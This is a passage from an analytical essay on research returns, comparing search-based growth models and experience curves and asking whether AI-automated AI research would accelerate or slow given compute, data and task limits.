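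| Distribution of efficiency | Growth of the best design | r | Gain when draws rise from 1,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 0.5 | N² | 2 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Pareto, k = 1 | N | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| Pareto, k = 2 | N^0.5 | 0.5 | 32-fold |
| Pareto, k = 10 | N^0.1 | 0.1 | 2-fold |
| Exponential | log N | Falls towards 0 | About 2-fold |

With an exponential tail, r is roughly 1/ln N, which is 0.14 after 1,000 draws and 0.07 after a million. Over this range, an exponential tail would be hard to distinguish from a Pareto tail with k = 10.

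*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a growth model on this kind of search to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), shows how Kortum arrived at the Pareto distribution. Whatever the distribution, the Nth idea has a 1/N chance of being the best so far, which makes it a record. The expected number of records after N ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.58. If research grows exponentially, records arrive at a constant rate.

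For productivity to grow steadily as well, each record must improve on the previous one by the same average percentage, however good the existing technology is. Only the Pareto distribution has this property. Kortum therefore inferred the shape of the tail from steady growth, so the model isn't independent evidence that the tail is Pareto.

Kortum also requires k to be above 1, which puts r below 1, because the average efficiency of a random design, k/(k − 1), becomes infinite as k falls to 1. This is a weak reason to rule out higher returns. Any real technology has a limit, which keeps the average finite whatever k is, and r can still be above 1 while the best design is far from that limit. The r of 5 for transistor density would require a k of 0.2, while the values for corn correspond to a k between about 4.5 and 7.

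The econometric estimates that Kortum cites imply even rarer successes. In these estimates, the response of productivity to the stock of past research is generally below 0.1, which corresponds to a k above 10. He notes that with returns this low, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. The theory of search does not favour a k of 1 over any of these values.

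### Combining existing ideas

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) finds it slightly uncomfortable to assume a Pareto tail, since economists usually try to derive such distributions from something else. He instead supposes that researchers combine existing ideas, as a cook combines ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes, or about a billion when n is 30.

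He then assumes a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential. The productivity of the best recipe then grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes. With n ingredients there are 2^n recipes, so this logarithm is n × log 2, and doubling the number of ingredients doubles productivity. If each researcher works through a fixed number of new ingredients a year, r is again 1. With a normal distribution, r would be 0.5. In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients follows a Jones law of its own, so r can take other values.

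This route to an r of 1 depends on researchers learning how good every recipe is, and the thirty-first ingredient alone adds another billion recipes. If testing each recipe takes the same effort, research input should count recipes instead of ingredients, and r again falls towards zero. The assumption is more reasonable if researchers can dismiss most combinations without trying them. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) raises the hypothetical, for science in general, that AI might make ideas so easy to generate and evaluate that the number of draws would grow faster than exponentially.

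Jones tests his model against Kortum's by counting valuable ideas. Kortum's Pareto tail implies a constant flow of them, because each is a proportional improvement, while Jones's thin tail with growing combinations implies smaller improvements and a rising flow. Jones reports that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which supports his model. Kortum found little trend in American patenting because he left out patents on foreign inventions, and he acknowledges that including them would have produced a clear rise, so the test depends partly on which patents are counted.

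### Designs with linked parts

Changing one part of a design often affects others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology whose total cost is the sum of its components' costs. Changing any component affects d components, including the one changed. At each attempt, a designer picks a component at random, draws new costs for the d components it affects, and keeps the changes only if the combined cost of those components falls.

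They find that cost eventually falls as the number of attempts to the power −1/(k × d), so in this model

r = 1/(k × d).

Linking components lowers r because several new costs must be low at the same time. When k is 1 and components are independent, halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If components are linked in pairs, halving the cost reduces that chance to a quarter of what it was. So r is 1 for independent components, 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for groups of three. The total number of components affects how long progress takes to reach this pattern, but doesn't change r.

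When some components have more links than others, the one that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. Progress may then stall for long periods and resume with a large jump. McNerney and colleagues confirm these patterns in simulations. They also propose a test on real technologies, comparing engineers' charts of the dependencies between parts with each technology's rate of improvement. This would be difficult because k also affects the rate and is hard to measure separately.

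Neural networks probably have linked parts too, which would explain why the separate gains Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformer components did not multiply together. Such links would make r less than 1/k, though their experiment doesn't measure d.

### Experience curves

Production costs often fall as a power of cumulative output, a pattern called an experience curve. Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. McNerney and colleagues give a typical fall of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which is an exponent of 0.32 because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. An exponent of 1 would mean a 50% fall. Their model gives an exponent close to 0.32 when costs are evenly spread and components are linked in threes.

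The exponent equals r only if cumulative output is a good measure of cumulative research. It would be if workers tried a fixed number of changes for every thousand units they made, or if the company paid for a fixed amount of research per unit. Otherwise the growth rates of output and research can be very different. If output grows at a continuous rate of 0.20 a year, an exponent of 0.32 implies that costs fall at a rate of 0.064. In that case, r is about 1.3 if research grows at 0.05, but 0.16 if research grows at 0.40.

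An experience curve also doesn't prove that production causes the improvement. If output grows exponentially, so does cumulative output, and costs that fall at a steady rate for any reason will trace the same curve. McNerney and colleagues list investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as alternative measures of effort, and say that people seriously disagree about which to use.

Typical experience curves therefore give little support to the idea that r is usually near 1. If research is measured by output, they imply that r is closer to 1/3.

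### What sequences of records show

Another way to examine the tail is to measure how much each new record improves on the last. If researchers draw independently from a fixed distribution with a Pareto tail, the average proportional improvement is the same for every record. With an exponential tail, the improvement at the nth record shrinks roughly as 1/n. With a lognormal tail, it eventually shrinks as 1/√n.

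Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, measured how improvements shrink with each new record. Their speedrunning dataset covers 1,731 world records for the fastest completion of a computer game, in 25 categories. Using the first ten records in each category, they estimate that the logarithmic improvement is proportional to the record number raised to the power −1.30 (standard error 0.11). For machine-learning benchmarks, where they measure progress by the log-odds of an error, the power is −0.57 (standard error 0.06).

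Neither result fits a Pareto tail, which implies a power of zero. The speedrunning figure is somewhat steeper than an exponential tail implies, and the machine-learning figure is close to what a lognormal tail implies. But these comparisons are weak. Speedrunning improvements must shrink eventually because nobody can finish a game in zero time. The machine-learning benchmarks average fewer than four measured improvements each, and Erdil and Sevilla say they can't establish whether those improvements shrink as a power or exponentially. Their exponents also describe progress per record without counting the effort behind it, so they are not estimates of r.

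The number of records is more informative, because N independent draws from a fixed distribution produce about ln N + 0.58 records, regardless of the shape of the distribution's tail. Each speedrunning category had at least 50 records. Producing that many by independent draws would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, far more than players could have made, so players must have been getting better or building on earlier runs.

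The same objection applies to AI research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent made about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. About 20 of the changes were improvements that worked together. Drawing 700 whole designs independently would be expected to set only about seven records, even with no previous work on the code.

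The model with separate components can produce more records, because each component has its own series. Cunningham and Shetty also report on a public contest that reduced the training time of a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold gain, through 77 records. If the training time were split equally among fifteen independent components, halving each component's time five times would produce the same gain in 75 steps. That is compatible with an r of 1, but we chose the number of components to fit. To estimate r, we would also need the number of failed attempts, which a count of records doesn't include.

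### From random search to AI research

None of these works uses random search to derive or estimate r for AI software. Muth studies production costs, as do McNerney and colleagues, while Kortum and Jones study economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues take the Jones law as their starting point for AI. Cunningham and Shetty come closest to a search model of AI research, which they compare to picking apples. In their model, people can find every apple, while AI agents work faster but reach only the low ones. Their formula for converting apples picked into efficiency has a free parameter, β, so the model can match any positive r for human research.

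They also have a more basic objection to Kortum's version. In random search, the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on the best efficiency reached so far. In practice, two equally efficient programs can differ in how many easy improvements remain, especially if an AI agent has already worked on one of them.

Real researchers also use what they know to decide what to try. Kortum rules this out by assuming that researchers can't choose which product their next idea will improve, and calls the assumption strong. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than their model. Using knowledge to guide the search doesn't necessarily change r. If experience lets researchers skip nine bad designs out of ten at every stage, they progress ten times as fast, but doubling their research still brings the same proportional gain.

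Better knowledge changes r if the advantage it gives grows as designs improve. With evenly spread costs, the chance of success falls in proportion to the cost c. If better knowledge made the chance fall only as the square root of c, the cost would fall as 1/N², and r would be 2.

Discoveries elsewhere can also add good designs to the set that researchers search. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search and basic research as shifting the distribution being searched. Suppose k is 3 and the number of draws grows at 0.3 a year. Search alone would make efficiency grow at 0.1 a year. If outside discoveries also make every design 0.2 log units better each year, efficiency grows at 0.3, and an analyst who divides that by the growth rate of draws gets an r of 1, even though 1/k is a third.

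A theory of search would explain values near 1 better if something pushed k towards 1. Chen (2023), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, presents a search model in which a Pareto index converges to 1. But that index describes the productivity of existing firms, and the designs researchers haven't tried may be distributed quite differently.

AI companies could investigate the tail directly, because they have records of failed experiments as well as successful ones. They could count how many of the methods they tried cut the required compute to a half, a quarter or an eighth. If the number of methods halves each time the compute halves, k is about 1, and if it falls to a quarter each time, k is about 2. The sample would have to include methods that researchers tried before they knew what was likely to work, since later choices would reflect their experience as well as the range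 of possible designs.

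## What a value near one means when AI does the research

With human researchers, an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 lead to similar outcomes. Efficiency grows steadily in both cases, but 50% faster when r is 1.2. The difference matters far more if AI systems do the research, because better methods then increase the supply of researchers.

In the simplest model, machines that can design better machines set off an intelligence explosion only if r is above 1. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" set one off, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

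### Why one is the threshold

Suppose that AI does all the research and a laboratory's stock of chips is fixed. When its methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input I is proportional to efficiency F. Putting F in place of I in the Jones law gives

growth rate of F = constant × F^(λ − β).

Since β equals λ/r, the exponent is λ × (1 − 1/r). Each doubling of F therefore takes

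2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is higher, the doublings get shorter, and if it is lower, they get longer. The value of λ doesn't affect the direction, only how quickly the pace changes.

The table shows a run of ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, when the first takes six months.

| r | Pace after ten doublings (λ = 1) | Time for all ten (λ = 1) | Pace after ten doublings (λ = 0.3) | Time for all ten (λ = 0.3) |
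|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 times slower | Over 500 years | 8 times slower | 15 years |
| 0.83 | 4.1 times slower | 10.3 years | 1.5 times slower | 6.1 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 5 years | Unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 times faster | 3.1 years | 1.4 times faster | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 32 times faster | 1.7 years | 2.8 times faster | 3.3 years |

For any r above 1, the equation eventually gives infinite efficiency. With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 1, this would happen after about 4.6 years, so the equation must stop holding before then.

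When the value is near 1, progress speeds up or slows down gradually. A thousandfold improvement makes progress about three times faster at 1.2 or four times slower at 0.83, and the change is much smaller if λ is low. It is also uncertain whether progress would speed up or slow down, because the estimates for chess and for frontier laboratories all have margins of error that include 1.

### How much research a better model can do

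The derivation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research. The true response could be smaller, since AI may do only part of the work, or larger, since more efficient training also produces more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × ε_(R,C) × ε_(C,A) > 1.

Here ε_(C,A) is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and ε_(R,C) is the elasticity of research input with respect to capability. The condition reduces to r > 1 if their product is 1, and to r > 2 if it is 0.5.

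With an r of 1 and their figure of 6.5 for ε_(C,A), the remaining elasticity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, in a survey the company published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point.

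At 9% a point, r would have to be about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89, which is just high enough, so the conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on setting r at 1.

The 9% figure is probably too high as a measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold rise in its productivity increases research effort by 59%, or about 3% per point. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase, and the response seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

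They also suggest calculating the response from spending. If laboratories minimize their costs, ε_(R,C) equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by an exponent for how much a more capable model is worth relative to more copies. Older studies imply an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3. When r is 1, ε_(R,C) has to reach 0.15, so a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and essentially all of it if the exponent is 0.15. The actual share is probably still well below half.

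### Efficiency and the share of tasks

A single measure of capability can't show that AI does some research tasks well and others not at all. Tadepalli models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI progress helps by reducing the compute needed for tasks AI already does and by enabling it to do new ones. He finds that both have to happen fast enough.

Tasks that only humans can do limit how much efficiency alone can increase research output. If AI can do half of the tasks, then under the central assumption about how easily one task can replace another, even unlimited AI labour would raise output to only 5.9 times what the human researchers could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly limit overall output.

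AI learning new tasks is also not enough without greater efficiency, because the same chips have to cover more work. If a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 900, its total research can't exceed the work of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns.

To state the two conditions, let AI efficiency rise as A^η and the human-only share of tasks fall as A^(−μ), where A is the level of technology. Acceleration then requires

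λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The left side of the first condition is r for efficiency, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07. The left side of the second is r for the limit that human-only tasks place on research, which he puts at 3.45. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

Both central values are above 1, but lowering the first by about 6% would prevent acceleration. In his simulations, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, the task condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

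Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published estimates, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Those estimates describe past AI development. His model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could make acceleration harder. In the model, some work always remains that only humans can do, so it can't describe a laboratory that has fully automated research.

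### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The role of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI perfectly replaces human researchers while research compute stays fixed. In terms of r, the conditions they derive for explosive growth are as follows.

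| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's weight in research |
| Below 1 (complements) | β below zero, so no positive r is enough |

If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour has a weight of one half, r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. An estimate of r based on the combined growth of staff and compute can therefore be above 1 without implying acceleration.

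The last row describes what happens eventually, and a lot of progress might come first. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weights and equal quantities. Unlimited AI labour could then at most double research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but could raise it as much as 512-fold if the elasticity is 0.9. So we can infer little about the next few years from an elasticity below 1 unless we also know how far below 1 it is.

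To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes costs will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity measures how much more. They estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would go with about 28% more compute per employee, which would make compute and labor good substitutes.

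Their second version counts the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, on the grounds that researchers need bigger experiments as those models grow. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

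The two versions differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that companies readily replaced labour with compute. The second uses the cost of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. With that measure, the same growing share suggests that companies needed experiments and had to pay the higher price.

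The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not observe research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also in doubt, because controlling for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version described research correctly.

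AI might also weaken the constraint by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant. If it improved along with the AI researchers, a fixed amount of compute could support a growing number of informative experiments.

### Research sectors that help one another

Progress can still accelerate when software r is below 1 if AI also does other kinds of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this as a network of sectors, with a matrix containing the strengths of the links between them. They show that growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies progress, is above 1.

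With two sectors, simple algebra gives the result. Let AI do all the research on both software and chips, with a fixed number of chips. The supply of AI labour is then proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency, and it grows at g_S + g_H. On a steady path,

g_S = r_S × (g_S + g_H) and g_H = r_H × (g_S + g_H).

Adding the two equations shows that steady growth requires r_S + r_H to equal 1. If the sum is higher, growth accelerates. Two sectors that each have an r of 0.6 would slow down on their own but accelerate together. If software had an r of 0.83, chips would need an r of only 0.17 for growth to be steady.

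Better chips have to be manufactured before they can run AI researchers, so this loop would be much slower than one within software. The loop also weakens if chip research needs people or physical experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, revenue that buys more compute could in principle produce acceleration without better algorithms. They expect such economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their main calculation.

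Links between parts of AI software can also hold progress back. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the part AI can't improve. A spurt also ends when a method gets close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can gain at most another factor of two.

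### Simulated speed-ups and the limits of software

To find out how fast progress might become, Davidson and Houlden simulated a laboratory that has just automated all of its AI research. In the Forethought simulations, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, every one of them as able as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. Physical compute stays fixed. Four inputs vary from one simulation to the next:

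| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r for AI labour with fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Immediate response of progress to more AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their r already includes labour's weight in research, which they put at one half, so an r of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4. The threshold stays at 1. This approach assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

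In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress took place within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years' worth did. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in years at recent rates and assume that software supplied half of it, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

These speed-ups depend less on r than one might expect. With the median initial speed-up of 8 and an r of exactly 1, a laboratory would make eight years of software progress in the first year, equivalent to four years of AI progress, and progress would not accelerate after the initial jump. Automating research can thus make progress much faster even when the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating it.

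The size of that jump is largely guesswork. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a software speed-up of about 10 when asked directly, and about 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model gives 15. They chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems might already have made many of the easy improvements.

Limits matter most when r starts only slightly above 1. Because r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, while a starting value of 2.4 stays above 1 for more than half of them. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 40 to 90 doublings away, the pace of progress peaks only about 13% to 32% above its level just after automation, then falls.

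Nobody knows where the limit is. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated research systems will need 100 to a million times as much compute to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They allow a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion for improvements on the brain, such as better learning material and direct communication between copies. They concede that gains this large would far exceed anything on record. Returns could also stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse long before it if further progress needs huge experiments.

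Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models made little difference to the simulation's results. In another version, which started earlier and had AI take over research gradually, the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but this version also assumed a higher r and a more distant limit.

### The cases for and against acceleration

The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues assemble bears on several parts of the feedback loop.

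| Issue | For acceleration | Against acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution so far | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | The inferred gain per index point is below the level needed if r is 1 |
| Returns to running more AI | OpenAI has rapidly increased the share of research compute that it uses for AI coding | In a METR experiment, agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending |
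| Compute | Careful choice of experiments might make up for having fewer of them | Both training runs and experiments may have to keep growing |
| Data | AI could help to design better training tasks | Filtering existing text may bring only a one-time gain |
| Breadth | AI that is good at narrow tasks might discover methods that make models better at everything | AI may improve mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check |
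| Politics | – | Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 |

The METR experiment is the most direct evidence on whether AI agents can keep improving AI software by themselves. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their returns then diminished much faster than the returns to human labour. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they may not apply to newer models or other kinds of research.

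Much of the evidence for acceleration concerns how useful AI is now, while much of the evidence against it concerns whether that usefulness can keep growing without more compute, data or human judgement. Both sets of evidence could be right, in which case automation would bring a large initial speed-up followed by a slowdown.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. An AI could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress, so Clark's higher forecast doesn't contradict the others.

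### What happens if compute stops growing

Most estimates of r come from years of rapid growth in compute, but the threshold of 1 applies to AI research with fixed compute. Whether the estimates still hold when compute is fixed depends on why they are near 1.

If efficiency rose partly because compute did, the historical r overstates the returns. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year and compute at 1.54. With the exponent of 0.33 from the retraining experiments, compute growth would account for about 0.51 of the 1.1, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. If research input also grew at 1.1, r would fall from 1 to about 0.55. With AI doing all the research and a λ of 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.8 times as long as the last.

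In the extreme case, algorithms are already ahead of the available compute, and better methods would bring no gains until the laboratory got more chips. The overstatement would be smaller if researchers could switch to methods suited to small training runs.

If the stock of chips is fixed, experimental compute can't grow either, so an r calculated from staff numbers alone is too high. An r calculated from both staff and compute avoids this bias, but the threshold is then above 1 because AI adds only labour.

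Erdil's explanation, in which laboratories balance spending on compute and efficiency, gives no reason for r to change. A laboratory that could no longer buy chips would probably spend the money on research instead, which would temporarily boost efficiency. But it would still lose compute's contribution to total progress, which would be about half if compute and efficiency had contributed equally.

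The outcome is less clear if r was near 1 because progress paid for research. Growth in such a field is steady only when r × φ equals 1, where φ measures how strongly funding responds to efficiency. Once AI does the research, progress would feed back into research mainly through AI labour instead of funding, and AI labour rises one for one with efficiency when compute is fixed. Growth would therefore stay steady if φ had been 1. If φ had been 2, r would be 0.5 and progress would slow down. If φ had been 0.5, r would be 2 and progress would accelerate rapidly.

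Under random search, the growth of efficiency depends on how much compute it takes to test a design. Suppose r is 1, as it is when designs' compute requirements are evenly spread. If better methods proportionally reduce the compute needed for every test, a fixed amount of compute can run more tests as efficiency rises, and efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. But tests that have to match the scale of the largest models don't need less compute as methods improve, because developers use the gains to train more capable models on the same compute. The number of tests a year would then be constant and proportional growth would slow, however many AI researchers were available to propose designs.

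If estimates cluster near 1 mainly because of the choice of fields and measurement error, they are weak evidence about AI with fixed compute. The true r could be 0.3 or 3, and the pace would then change much more abruptly than at 0.83 or 1.2, where the change is gradual.
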